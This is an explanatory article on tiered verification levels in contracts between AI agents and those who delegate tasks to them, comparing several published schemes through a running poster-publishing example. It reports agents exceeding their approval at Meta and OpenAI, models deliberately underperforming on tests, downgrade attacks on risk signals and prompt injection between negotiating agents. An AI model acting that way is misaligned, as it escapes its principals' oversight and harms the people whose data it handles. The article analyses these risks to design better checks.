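# Verification levels in delegated AI task contracts

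## Task contracts and why checking comes in levels

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to plan work and carry it out with tools such as a browser, an image generator or a payment account. People give agents whole tasks, and agents can pass parts of those tasks to other agents, which may belong to strangers. Tiered verification is a family of proposals, most of them from 2025 and 2026, for agreeing in advance how thoroughly to check the work. The two sides choose one of a few named levels of checking and write it into the task's contract.

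A small company might ask an agent to generate a marketing poster and publish it through the company's social media account. The agent needs an image model and a brief to generate the poster, and credentials to publish it, meaning the password or access token that lets it post in the company's name. *Agentic Peer-to-Peer Networks* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for networks in which personal agents hire one another. It uses this job as its test case because the job combines heavy computation with an action that has side effects.

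If the poster comes out badly, the company asks for another and has lost a few minutes and the price of a run. A bad post is harder to undo, because deleting it doesn't remove screenshots or correct the plans of customers who wrote down the wrong date. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) defines an action as reversible if the system that ran it can restore the earlier state without anyone else's cooperation. Software can apply this definition, under which posting to a public channel is irreversible.

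In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had put 53 images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites, behind unlisted links. The hosting companies helped take most of them down. According to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026), OpenAI was still trying to get the rest removed, and it could not warn the users because it had no way to match the images to them.

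Deletion can also come too late. At Meta in March 2026, an employee asked an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted its answer to an internal forum without the employee's approval. The advice was wrong, and another employee followed it. For almost two hours, engineers could see company and user data they weren't authorised to see, according to Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*. Meta replied that nobody had mishandled user data, that the agent had only answered a question, and that other checks by the engineer would have prevented the trouble. Even by Meta's account, someone still needed to check the answer, in this case the engineer who read it.

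The two halves of the poster job need different checks. Looking at the finished image may be enough for the poster, since a bad one can be redone, but most of the checking for the post has to happen before the agent acts. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on what users may let agents do with their accounts, argues more generally that standards should tighten when an agent moves from handling information to taking action, and tighten again when the action is irreversible, financially material, legally significant or potentially harmful to third parties.

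### The terms of the contract

The principal is the person or AI system that hands over a task, and the agent is the AI system that accepts and performs it. Papers also call the principal a requester, client or delegator, and the agent an executor, server or delegatee. One program can be both a principal and an agent. If the company's own assistant hires one agent to draw the poster and another to post it, the assistant is the principal of both.

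A task contract is a machine-readable agreement between them. The version Wang and colleagues propose contains the scope of the work, a budget in computing time or tokens (the units of text a model processes), a deadline, privacy limits and the required verification level. For the poster, the contract might call for one image and one post to one account by Friday, with no access to the customer list.

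A verification level, which many authors call a tier, is a named grade of checking that the contract requires. Checking produces evidence, meaning anything that bears on whether the work meets the contract, such as the result of a small test, a signed receipt, a log of what the agent did, or the poster itself. Assurance is the confidence that the evidence justifies. A lot of evidence can provide little assurance if it concerns the wrong thing. For example, a signed receipt for a post that went out at nine on Friday is good evidence that the post went out, but it gives no reason to believe that the poster has the right date on it.

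The principal needs evidence because it sees the result but not the agent's effort or method. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, apply it to AI agents and distinguish two gaps in the principal's knowledge. Before the contract, the agent may know more about its own abilities than the principal does (adverse selection). Afterwards, the principal cannot observe what the agent does (moral hazard). In their goldmine example of moral hazard, an owner who pays a fixed wage and cannot watch the miner gets little effort and an expected profit of $1,000. A $100 bonus, paid only when the miner finds plenty of gold, raises the expected profit to about $1,433.

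The bonus works because anyone can see the gold, but much delegated work is harder to observe. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, point out that the customer of a remote AI service sees only the output, so a provider can quietly run a smaller model than the one it advertises. Conflicting aims alone are not enough to cause this kind of problem. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) notes that in the idealised economic model, a principal with the same information as the agent could write a contract that brings even a self-interested agent into line. Checking gives the principal some of the information it lacks.

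Whether AI agents have interests of their own is a separate dispute. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, think that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but they expect this to change as agents come to act for many different owners. They also cite controlled experiments in which models deliberately underperformed on tests. The poster job can go wrong even without a scheming model, because the firm that runs the agent saves money by using a cheaper model.

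### Inability, honest error and cheating

Delegated work can fail because the agent is unable to do it. For example, an agent may advertise image generation when its model cannot draw a legible slogan, or it may have lost the permission to post that it had last week. Wang and colleagues call the second problem capability drift, in which an agent stays reachable on the network after a flat battery or a policy change has left it unable, or no longer allowed, to take the job.

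An able agent can also make an honest error. For example, it might read 5/12 as the fifth of December when the company meant the twelfth of May, and put the wrong date on an otherwise good poster. An agent, or its owner, can cheat by billing for an expensive image model while running a cheap one, reporting a review that never took place, or copying the company's contacts while logged in to the company's account.

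The distinction matters because no single check catches all of these. Requesting a small sample poster before the real job exposes an agent that cannot draw. The sample is much less effective against honest error, since an agent that gets dates right nine times in ten will probably pass. It is less effective still against a cheat that recognises the sample as a test and does it properly. Looking at the finished poster catches the wrong date, whatever the cause, but misses the copied contacts.

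Inability, honest error and cheating can look the same from outside, but they need different remedies. Tomašev and colleagues write that work passed between AI agents is so opaque that nobody can tell incompetence from malice. If an agent is unable to do the task, the principal can hire another, and if it made an honest error, the principal can ask for a correction. To guard against cheating, the principal needs the agent to have something to lose, such as its reputation or a deposit.

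### Why one level for everything fails

Checking all AI work thoroughly is slow and expensive. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, measured this on 220 professional tasks that took human experts an average of 404 minutes and cost an average of $361 in wages. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, produced a draft in about four and a half minutes for about 76 cents. An expert needed 109 minutes to review one, at a cost of $86, more than a hundred times the cost of the draft. GPT-5 alone was about 90 times faster than an expert, but when an expert reviewed every draft and fully redid those that fell short, the process was only 1.12 times faster than the expert working alone. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates from the same figures that even with flawless drafts, an expert who still read them in full could not have been more than 3.6 times faster.

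Those were long tasks, and the review times come from graders seeing each task for the first time. A poster is quicker to look over than a legal brief, but looking at it does not reveal which model made it. With the strongest methods for finding that out, the provider attaches a cryptographic proof that a declared computation ran. Anyone can check the proof within seconds, but producing it is slow. Xia and colleagues report that the overhead varies a great deal between systems, and that for one kind of model training, producing the proof takes about a thousand times as long as the step it certifies.

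Tomašev and colleagues conclude that negotiating, contracting and verifying can take more resources than a short, safe, predictable task is worth, and that such tasks should skip these steps. Metere argues that people who must approve every irreversible step soon approve them all without reading, so requiring human approval for every risky action is not a reliable safeguard.

Trusting everyone saves money until something goes wrong. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts grade the GPT-5 drafts that had lost to a human's work. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and roughly 3% were catastrophic, a category that includes insulting a customer or recommending fraud. An insult does the company no harm while it stays in a draft, but it can if an unchecked agent posts it on the company's public account. By then, the agent has also had access to the company's credentials and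 any private files that came with the brief.

Misplaced trust can also look efficient, because it reduces checking. In an experiment by Lijo, an AI reviewer checked briefs with nine figures each against company filings. When told that the drafter erred ten times less often than it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief than when it knew the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. This was a small experiment with one model, but the temptation to check less is general. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of having people verify it, so checking some tasks becomes uneconomic even where it is technically possible. Competition then pushes firms to deploy unverified work, the paper argues.

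Levels are the compromise, with light checks where little can go wrong and more demanding methods for the rest. Metere, whose four-level scheme grades the add-on instructions and scripts that agents load, worries that if trust were scored on a continuous scale, an agent could argue for a higher score a little at a time. A few fixed levels force a yes-or-no decision, which someone can audit later and revoke in a single step. The drawback is that very different jobs end up under the same label.

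Several groups have had this idea. In *ERC-8004*, a specification for agents that find one another through the Ethereum blockchain, De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) propose making security proportional to the value at risk. Their examples range from ordering a pizza to medical diagnosis.

### The scheme of Wang and colleagues

Wang and colleagues contrast agents' work with file sharing. Someone who downloads a file can verify it by computing its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. An agent's work has no expected hash to match, so they replace that single test with three levels of checking.

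| Level | Tasks | What the principal relies on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low risk: public or self-contained tasks | Track record, from the principal's own history with the agent or a shared ledger; signed receipts are optional |
| 2 | Medium risk | Trial tasks: small puzzles or sample jobs before the real work |
| 3 | High risk: private inputs or irreversible effects | Attestation, a signed statement of which software is running, usually rooted in hardware; and tool traces, ordered logs of the agent's external actions |

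In their version of the poster job, agents that might draw the poster must complete level 2 trial tasks, and if one fails, the principal tries another candidate. The agent that publishes the poster must supply signed receipts and traces. The level is therefore set for each step rather than for the whole job, and it can also change with the inputs. A poster made from photographs of an unreleased product would belong at level 3 because the photographs are private, even though the company could redo the image as often as it liked.

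A task passes through five steps:

1. Negotiation. The principal proposes a contract with a task identifier, a level, a resource budget and policy limits. The agent accepts only if its owner's policy permits, and it may refuse or scale down the job, for instance to save battery.
2. Validation before execution. At level 2 the principal sends trial tasks. At level 3 it checks the attestation. Either way it does so before handing over anything sensitive, so the company's photographs and access token stay at home until the agent has passed.
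3. Sandboxed execution. The agent works inside an isolated environment that intercepts and logs its calls to outside services. Its permissions cover what the contract authorises and nothing more: one post to one account.
4. Submission of evidence. The agent returns the result with a signed package. This contains receipts with timestamps, tool traces in a form that makes later tampering detectable and, at level 3, an attestation that ties the result to the secure hardware.
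5. Settlement. Valid evidence updates the agent's standing. Missing or inconsistent evidence leads to a dispute marker on its record.

The order of these steps matters a great deal for the post, because only negotiation, validation and the sandbox come early enough to prevent harm. A dispute marker will not recall a post, though it may warn the next principal. The order hardly matters for the poster itself.

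None of the five steps also tests the poster itself. Trial tasks help screen out agents that can't do the work, and attestation and traces make cheating harder, but a poster with the wrong date can still come with valid attestation and traces. A company that cares about the date has to add its own check, ideally between drawing the poster and publishing it.

Wang and colleagues assume that some agents will create fake identities, exaggerate their abilities, return low-effort work, steal data or collude to inflate one another's reputations. They also assume that standard cryptography holds and that nobody can forge an attestation without a stolen key or compromised secure hardware.

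All of this is a design proposal. It reports a simulation of some parts, in which no real agents drew or posted anything. The problems it lists as unsolved include common formats for contracts and evidence, incentives, and the handling of disputes.

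## How policy assigns a task to a level

Wang and colleagues place public or self-contained tasks at level 1 and tasks with private inputs or irreversible effects at level 3. Tasks don't arrive with those labels, so for software to choose the level, somebody has to write a policy that takes facts about a task and returns a level.

### Six features of a task

Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a delegated task, six of which directly affect how much checking it needs. One is criticality, which is how important the task is and how severe the consequences are if it goes wrong. Criticality is low for drawing the poster and higher for publishing it.

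The right response to a failed task depends partly on whether the task is reversible. Tomašev and colleagues would let the system automatically hand a failed reversible task to another agent, but if the task is irreversible and critical, they want the system to stop or call a person.

Verifiability is how hard and expensive it is to check that the result is right. A principal can delegate a mathematical proof or code with good tests to a stranger, because the check works whether or not the stranger is honest. Open-ended research needs either an agent the principal already trusts or a lot of costly oversight.

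Subjectivity is how much success depends on preference. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of designing a compelling logo, where a person has to say what they want and respond to several attempts. The poster is subjective in the same way, but the post either went to the right account with the approved image or it didn't.

Uncertainty covers ambiguity in the inputs, the surroundings or the chance of success. "A poster for the spring sale" leaves more to guesswork than a brief that includes the exact text and date. Contextuality is how much background information the agent needs and how sensitive that information is. A task that needs little background can go to a less trusted agent.

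The two halves of the poster job are opposites on most of these features. Drawing the poster needs little assurance, but a program can't check it for good taste. Publishing it needs a lot of assurance, and a program can easily compare the text and image with the approved version, but it must do so before the post goes out.

### A cheap task on private data

The features can also conflict within a single step. Suppose the company wants to sort 2,000 customers into sales regions by postcode. The work costs a few cents, and a mistake means somebody gets a flyer for the wrong branch. A lookup table gives the right answer, so the task requires no taste and involves little uncertainty. But the customer list contains names, home addresses and past purchases.

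Tomašev and colleagues give no formula for combining the features. If a policy averaged them, this task would get a low level, since five of the six favour light checking. Under the rule of Wang and colleagues, private inputs alone are enough for level 3. This rule fits the danger better, because a leaked customer list does the same damage however simple the sorting was, and even a perfect set of regions doesn't show whether the agent kept a copy.

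Personal agents handle mail, calendars and photographs all day. If private input alone were enough to assign a task to level 3, most of their work would end up there, and the company would be back to using one expensive level for almost everything.

In this case, the company can instead change the task by sending only the postcode and a row number, and matching the regions to the names on its own computer. The agent then receives almost nothing private, which justifies a lower level. A policy should therefore classify what the agent will receive.

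### What published schemes base their levels on

A task's criticality, reversibility and sensitive context determine how much assurance the principal needs, while its verifiability and subjectivity determine which checks can provide that assurance. Published schemes weigh these factors differently, so their levels differ.

ERC-8004, by De Rossi and colleagues, makes security proportional to the value at risk and offers three trust models: reputation based on client feedback, validators who re-run the job with their own money at stake, and hardware attestation. A later version, published by Ethereum, adds cryptographic proofs that a particular AI model produced an output. Developers choose among the trust models, and neither version specifies how much value at risk calls for which one. The specification also leaves payments to other protocols, so a validation request has no field for the price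 of the job or the possible loss.

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), a design for an economy of agents with many different owners, gives more weight to the type of output. Its execution process has three tiers of checking. Tier 1 compares hashes when the output is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same result. Tier 2 has several agents repeat a high-value task and checks whether their results match, and tier 3 sends contested outputs to people. These conditions overlap, because a high-value task can also have a deterministic output. The planned experiment concerns the economy as a whole, so it will not show whether the tiers sort tasks well.

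*PACT* (Sharma, 2026) is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. It uses four labels for classes of evidence: T0-reexec (repeating the computation), T1-tee (hardware attestation), T2-zkml (a cryptographic proof of the model's computation) and T3-jury (arbitrators with money at stake). The numbers do not rank the classes by strength. Sharma writes that security depends largely on the exact checking procedure, which the contract names separately.

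The table applies each scheme to the poster job and the customer list. Only Wang and colleagues classified the poster job themselves; the other entries follow from each scheme's criteria.

| Scheme | Basis of the levels | Drawing the poster | Publishing it | Sorting customers by region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Risk | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 3, because the input is private |
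| De Rossi and colleagues | Value at risk | Reputation | Depends on what a bad post could cost | Reputation if "value" means the price; more if it includes the cost of a leak |
| Ruan and Zhang | Type of output, value, and whether anyone contests the result | Tier 3 if anyone contests it | Tier 2 if it counts as high-value; tier 3 if anyone contests it | Tier 1, a comparison of hashes |
| Sharma | Class of evidence | T3-jury | T0-reexec, with a program that compares the post with the approved version | T0-reexec, or T1-tee to protect the list |

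Sorting the customers is at the top of one scheme and the bottom of another. Wang and colleagues give publishing a higher number than drawing, and Sharma does the reverse. An agent that accepts "level 3" without knowing which scheme the principal uses knows little about what it has agreed to. A conversion table wouldn't solve this, because the schemes measure different things.

Evidence alone doesn't form a single ranking either. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) specifies a protocol for deciding, before payment, whether an agent met its obligations. Of its six classes of evidence, the weakest is the agent's own report, followed by the agent's signature. Above those are a statement from a third-party witness and a receipt from a disinterested outside system, then hardware attestation, and finally cryptographic proof.

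The witness statement and the receipt are deliberately left unranked, because a witness reports having seen an event while a receipt records that a system processed a transaction. The classes therefore form a partial order, in which some pairs have a higher and a lower member and others do not. A contract that requires at least a witness statement does not accept a receipt in its place. If a verifier relies on both, its evidence counts only as the class below them, the agent's signature. Adding a good receipt to a good witness statement can therefore disqualify a verdict that the witness statement alone would have supported.

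De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan rank attestation above receipts, but for a company that wants to know whether its post went out, a receipt from the social network is better evidence. The receipt shows that the post exists, while an attestation about the agent's machine may show only which software ran there.

### Minimum levels and tasks too small to check

Tomašev and colleagues expect agents in a competitive market to drop expensive checks to win on price and speed. They therefore want whoever governs the market to set safety floors, which are verification steps that are mandatory for whole classes of task, such as payments or handling health data.

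In De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan's scheme, each contract sets a minimum class of evidence for financially material settlements. A verifier that relies on even one weaker item gets no vote. They prove that no such settlement can rest on evidence below the minimum. As they acknowledge, the proof follows immediately from the definitions. It also assumes that verifiers honestly report which evidence they used.

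The parties choose this minimum themselves, so a principal and an agent who both want to keep the price down can agree to accept the agent's own word. That choice is theirs to make if only the two of them stand to lose. But the people on the customer list are not parties to the contract, so a minimum that protects them has to come from outside it.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a "complexity floor" for tasks worth less than the overhead of delegating them. Tasks with low criticality, high certainty and short duration fall below it and can skip the whole procedure.

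Sorting the customer list meets all three conditions, even though the data are private. Any mandatory minimum must therefore override the exemption for small tasks, or those tasks become the easiest way to get private data past the checks. If the required check costs more than the work is worth, the company can do the sorting on its own computer.

Strong checking also costs more than some users can afford. Tomašev and colleagues support tiered service, with cheap delegation for routine tasks and high assurance for critical ones, but worry that safety could become a luxury good. People with fewer resources might have to accept unverified work and suffer more of the failures. The paper proposes guaranteeing every user a baseline of "minimum viable reliability".

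If users pay for that baseline, the burden is heaviest on the cheapest work, because a ten-cent check adds 0.2% to the price of a $50 job but 50% to the price of a 20-cent job. Cheap checks make the baseline much easier to afford, which is one reason to follow Sharma's advice to choose the cheapest procedure that detects the failures one cares about, even if another sounds stronger.

### Splitting a task until its parts can be checked

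Under what Tomašev and colleagues call contract-first decomposition, a principal may delegate a task only if the outcome can be verified precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the principal keeps splitting the task until each part matches an available verification method, such as a formal proof or an automated test.

*When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) gives an example of a part that is small enough: copy a file to another site and confirm that it arrived. The contract includes a condition that a machine can check, the start time and deadline, the component responsible, and what to do if the copy fails. A separate program with read-only access looks for the file, and the agent's own report doesn't count as evidence.

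Much of the poster can be split in the same way. One program can check the image's dimensions, another can compare the date with the brief, and a third can look for the company's current logo. But splitting the task further can't produce a test of whether the poster is any good. Tomašev and colleagues accept that subjective tasks lead to disagreements even with precise criteria, so they add a dispute procedure. A strict contract-first rule would forbid the company to delegate the design at all, so a person's approval has to count as the check for work like this.

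Splitting a task also adds overhead, because every part may need its own contract, agent and check. As the parts get smaller, more of them become too small to be worth delegating. In Ruan and Zhang's design, each round of splitting requires a vote in which at least 60% of the agents take part. The combined result can also fail even when every part passes its own check, as when one agent writes a correct headline in English and another writes correct details in German.

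### Raising and lowering the level as results come in

A level that depends only on the task stays the same however well or badly the agent performs. *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions* (Zagarella, 2026), another Internet-Draft, describes levels that can change. Before an action proceeds, the system derives the required level from a risk signal and allows the action only if it meets that level.

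The verification requirement depends on the kind of action. For confirming a user's identity, the levels range from checking a single factor to checking several. For carrying out a task, the lowest level lets the agent act alone. The next has it prepare a draft for a person to confirm, and the highest blocks it until a person authorises the action. For choosing a computing resource, such as an AI model, the levels range from using one resource to comparing the answers of several.

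Zagarella leaves the calculation of risk to each deployment but offers a reference design for adjusting the levels. One failed check immediately raises the requirement for that class of action by one level. The requirement drops again only after the agent's pass rate stays above a threshold for a set number of evaluation rounds. Suppose the company chooses ten rounds, and its publishing agent puts the wrong caption on a post. From the next post on, a person must confirm each draft until the agent's pass rate has stayed above the threshold for ten rounds.

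The argument for this asymmetry is that a missed safety failure usually does far more harm than unnecessary checking. If the waiting period is too long, though, a false alarm can hold back a reliable agent for weeks. The rule also depends on checks continuing after the level drops. If a lower level means fewer checks, failures become harder to notice just when the agent has more freedom, and the pass rate looks better than it should. The draft is a specification and reports no measurements.

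### An older system in government purchasing

Buyers had this problem long before AI agents. Part 46 of the US Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchasing, sorts contract quality requirements into four categories, which *Subpart 46.2* (2026) sets out:

1. Commercial products and services. The government relies on the seller's existing quality system, with an exception for products that buyers customarily inspect during production.
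2. Purchases at or below a dollar limit called the simplified acquisition threshold. The seller does all the inspection and testing before delivery, unless a contracting officer decides that the government needs to test the goods first or judge the seller's internal processes.
3. Standard inspection. The seller maintains an inspection system that the government finds acceptable and keeps full records. The government may inspect work in progress.
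4. Higher-level requirements, for complex or critical items. The contract adds a quality standard such as ISO 9001, which covers how the seller manages its work.

A revised version of Part 46, *FAR Overhaul*, keeps the same four categories. They depend variously on the market, the price and the item, so they don't form a single ranking. For small purchases, the officer has to weigh the nature and intended use of the goods, the possible losses from defects, the chance that the seller will replace or correct bad work without a dispute, and the cost of detailed inspection. These factors overlap considerably with those in the AI proposals, but the chance of undisputed replacement or correction is a useful addition, because a bad poster is a much smaller problem if the agent will draw another.

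The regulation's definition of complexity also suits AI work. An item is complex if its quality is not wholly visible in the finished product, so the buyer has to establish it through tests and controls during the work. A poster is simple if the buyer cares only about how it looks, but complex if the buyer paid for it to be made with a particular image model. Criticality also depends on the application, so the same part can be critical in one use and ordinary in another.

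### When the classifier gains from a low level

A principal that pays for the checks saves money by classifying a task as low risk, and it may not bear the full loss if a leak harms its customers. The agent may also prefer a low level, because it means less work and less chance of exposure. Under the later text of ERC-8004 that Ethereum publishes, the agent's owner or operator must file the validation request and name the validator in it, so the party whose work needs checking starts the check and chooses who performs it.

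Zagarella calls one form of this problem a downgrade. An attacker can lower the requirement by influencing the risk signal or getting an action classified as a different kind. This doesn't trigger a refusal, so nothing appears to have gone wrong. The draft recommends protecting the risk data, recording which measure produced it, and watching for requirements that drift below those for similar past actions. These steps can reveal a change, but they won't catch an error that was there from the start, such as when a company has always classified its customer list as public data.

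Splitting a task into smaller ones is another way around the policy. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an adversary can hide a harmful aim by breaking it into harmless-looking tasks. The same method works against a value threshold, because ten payments of $90 may each qualify for light checking when one payment of $900 would not. A policy based on value therefore has to add up related tasks before it assigns a level.

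It helps if whoever does the work doesn't also choose the verification level. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, an operator fills in the contract from a template before the agent receives the task. Under *FAR Overhaul*, the government office responsible for the technical requirements prescribes the inspection and testing, and it must approve any other inspection method the seller recommends. Ruan and Zhang have people set the minimum deposits and reputation rules, but the agents collectively set budgets, deadlines and quality thresholds, so they still have some influence over the standard for their own work.

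Under all of these arrangements, the buyer still has an interest in cheap checking. For the customers on the list, it matters more that someone outside the contract can set a minimum level and see how the company classified their data. Zagarella's proposed record would make such a review possible because it includes the risk value, the required level, whether the action met that level, and whether the check came before the action.

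## How the parties agree on a level and write it into the contract

Policy sets a task's verification level, but the agent must still agree to be checked at that level. The level binds both parties when they sign a contract that includes it.

### From request to signature

In the design of Wang and colleagues, an agent first advertises itself with a capability descriptor, a signed record of the service it offers, its network address, its policies (for example, that it keeps no logs) and when the record expires. The principal ignores any descriptor that has a bad signature, has expired, or carries a hash that doesn't match the advertised version of the service. Because anyone can read a descriptor, it contains little detail. The agent reveals its exact tools and the state of its credentials only over an encrypted connection, once a contract has fixed the purpose, scope and level of the work.

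The principal then proposes a contract with the required level, and the agent accepts, refuses or scales down the job according to its owner's policy. Under the protocol of de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, the two sides can keep changing the terms until they sign. Every later step refers to the signed version.

Even after the parties sign, it isn't safe to send a customer list until the trial task or attestation check is done. Tomašev and colleagues also want proof that the right, unmodified software is running in protected hardware before any sensitive data is sent.

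This order makes it harder to agree on a price, since an agent can't easily quote for data it hasn't seen. Sharma allows the principal to publish a sample of the input, but warns that a real sample gives production data to strangers who have signed nothing. The sample should therefore be synthetic or anonymized. If it has to be real data, the agent should first promise confidentiality, although the protocol can't enforce the promise. For the job of sorting 2,000 customers into sales regions, the company could invent twenty customers with realistic postcodes.

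### When the levels overlap and when they don't

Suppose the company uses the three levels of Wang and colleagues and requires at least level 2 for drawing the poster. One agent supports levels 1 and 2, because it will do trial tasks but has no secure hardware for attestation. Only level 2 suits both sides, so they write it into the contract. If the agent also supported level 3, the company would normally still choose level 2, because level 2 already meets its policy and attestation costs extra.

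Now suppose the poster must include photographs of an unreleased product. The private input raises the company's minimum to level 3, which this agent can't provide, so no contract forms. Offering to work for half the price wouldn't help, because a discount doesn't protect the photographs. The company can look for an agent with secure hardware, or it can order the poster without the photographs and add them itself. The company has lost only a little time, because the photographs never left its computers.

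Setting a minimum level works only if the levels are ranked. The four labels in PACT aren't ranked, so a principal using them has to list every kind of check it would accept and look for one the agent also accepts.

In PACT, a service called the facilitator holds the money and applies the contract's rules, and it must also support the chosen check. The facilitator in Sharma's example supports testing the finished result or searching step by step for a disputed error, but not repeating all the work. A principal that insists on full repetition would need another facilitator, even if the agent agreed.

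### How much is open to bargaining

*VCAP* (Stone, 2026), an Internet-Draft from the company SwarmSync.AI, lets the agent accept, decline or make a counter-offer on price, scope and deadline. The agent may also suggest a method of verification. The principal can reply with another counter-offer, and VCAP sets no limit on the number of rounds.

The first version of PACT, from July 2026, gave agents little room to negotiate the level. The principal broadcast a call for bids that stated the required level, and each agent submitted a sealed bid that committed it to that level, a price and a deposit. By default, the lowest bidder won and received the second-lowest price, a rule intended to make honest bidding the best strategy.

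Sharma recommended against free-form negotiation between unattended agents because one agent can talk another into bad terms. It can also hide instructions in its messages that the other agent's model follows, an attack called prompt injection. The September version drops the auction because Sharma considers it separable from settlement, and the parties can now reach their terms however they like. The ready-made contracts in *When the Consumer Is an Agent* leave the agent less to negotiate.

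Tomašev and colleagues see more value in negotiation. They expect agents, sometimes joined by people, to discuss a task in natural language before anyone accepts a bid, so that the terms reflect both what the user wants and what the market can supply. The parties can still keep a fixed minimum level if they negotiate the price, the deadline and the brief but not the minimum itself. If the minimum is also negotiable, they can lower it in exchange for a discount.

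### What the agent needs protected

Tomašev and colleagues want contracts to protect the agent as rigorously as they protect the principal. They ask for compensation if the principal cancels, and for a right to renegotiate if outside events change the job. The two Internet-Drafts offer little of this. Stone's draft lets either side cancel before delivery but sets no compensation, and Sharma's list of contract states doesn't include cancellation. An agent that has to pay in advance for hours of computing would need to add its own compensation clause.

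The agent may also have secrets, such as its prompts or working methods, that a complete log of its work could reveal. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the parties to agree in advance how often the agent reports, who may inspect its work and which data stay private. A trusted service could send the principal anonymised progress reports instead of the raw logs.

Another risk to the agent is a principal who takes the work and then refuses to pay. *Agent-OSI* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a prototype marketplace for generated images. The agent sends a signed quote tied to one request, so nobody can alter the price or reuse the quote for another job. When the image is ready, the buyer receives only its hash and a record of how the agent made it. The buyer gets the image once the job meets the condition for releasing the payment.

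The agent also needs a standard that stays fixed. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system in which both parties sign a formal contract and run the agent inside an isolated environment called the Airlock. Both check the Airlock's software before they sign. In an invented example, a family hires a travel agency's agent, and the Airlock holds a fee of €300. The agency gets the fee once its agent proves that it has booked three nights and obtained a visa, and the family doesn't need to approve the payment. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the money back.

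The parties can agree on a fixed procedure even for matters of taste. The family's contract requires hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and the parties choose the AI model and prompt for the rating when they sign. When the agency's agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, the model rates the hotel 5. That rating is recorded, so asking again returns the same result. The company could also name a model and prompt to decide whether its poster looks professional. That would give both sides a stable standard, though not necessarily a good one. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's constraints hold whatever the agent does, given assumptions about the software and tools, but they acknowledge that enforcement can't repair a contract with the wrong terms.

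### The Verifiable Task Contract

PACT's contract format, the Verifiable Task Contract, shows what a signed agreement might contain. The current version, dated 4 September 2026, is a work in progress by Sharma, who is independent of any organisation. It is labelled experimental and expires on 8 March 2027. A reference program runs 66 checks on the contract format and the worked figures, but Sharma knows of no buyer, seller or facilitator that exchanges messages under the protocol.

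The example contract is for a data transformation job. The price is 180 USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, and the agent puts up a deposit of 18. These are the fields that deal with checking:

| Field | What it fixes | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Tier | The level, meaning the class of evidence | T0-reexec |
| Profile | The exact checking procedure | Acceptance: run an agreed test on the result |
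| Criteria hash | The contents of that test | A SHA-256 hash |
| Declared detection probability | The minimum chance that someone detects, proves and rules on a breach in time | 1.0 |
| Release mode | When the agent gets paid | On-verification |
| Challenge window | How long others have to submit proof that the work was bad | 3,600 seconds (one hour) |

The parties must also state where the detection probability comes from. In "certain" mode, a verifier checks every delivery, and Sharma sets the probability at 1. In "committed-sample" mode, the verifier checks a declared fraction, chosen by a draw that neither side can bias. In "open" mode, the parties rely on outsiders to report bad work. Sharma doesn't allow this as the only source of assurance, because no outsider is obliged to check the work.

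A probability of 1 makes sense only if a breach means failing the agreed test. If the test misses one in five of the faults the principal cares about, checking every delivery still catches only 80% of them.

The facilitator uses the declared probability to decide whether the agent's deposit is large enough. For the $180 job, an $18 deposit is enough if the declared probability is 1. If it is 0.9, the facilitator must refuse the contract and ask for a $20 deposit.

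There are four release modes:

- On-verification: the agent gets paid after the verifier records a pass. This is the default, and the only mode that every facilitator must support.
- On-window: the agent gets paid when the challenge window closes, if nobody has made a successful challenge.
- Optimistic: the agent gets paid on delivery, before any verdict, but only up to the value of its deposit.
- Unsecured: the agent gets paid on delivery without that limit. Sharma describes this as extending credit.

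The July version had only optimistic release. Sharma now estimates that tying up a deposit large enough to make early payment safe would usually cost the agent more than ten times what it gains from being paid early.

In the default mode, the challenge window opens when the verifier records its verdict. The agent receives payment after a pass, but the facilitator keeps the deposit until the window closes, so some money remains to compensate the principal if someone proves the verdict wrong. If the deadline passes without a valid delivery, the facilitator returns the price to the principal and takes compensation from the deposit.

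All four modes control only money. For the publishing half of the poster job, the company could define the delivery as a draft and let the agent publish it only after the draft passes.

### Two procedures under one label

The July version had a level but no profile. Sharma gives an example of why a contract needs both. Under T0-reexec, a verifier could either repeat the whole data transformation and compare the outputs, which costs about as much as doing the job, or run an agreed test on the finished file for a small fraction of one percent of the price. The example contract sets aside 50 cents for verification, or 0.28% of the price.

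The two procedures therefore differ in cost by more than a hundredfold, though this is an order-of-magnitude estimate. An agent that agreed only to "T0-reexec" would not know which of the two it had accepted.

Full repetition and an agreed test catch different faults. Full repetition reveals any difference in the output, but it works only if the computation gives the same result every time. An honest agent that uses an AI model could fail this check because the model's answers vary. An agreed test can allow for such variation, but it catches only the faults its author thought of.

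PACT has a third profile, called bisection, which narrows a dispute down to a single step and checks only that step. The work this takes grows much more slowly than the size of the job.

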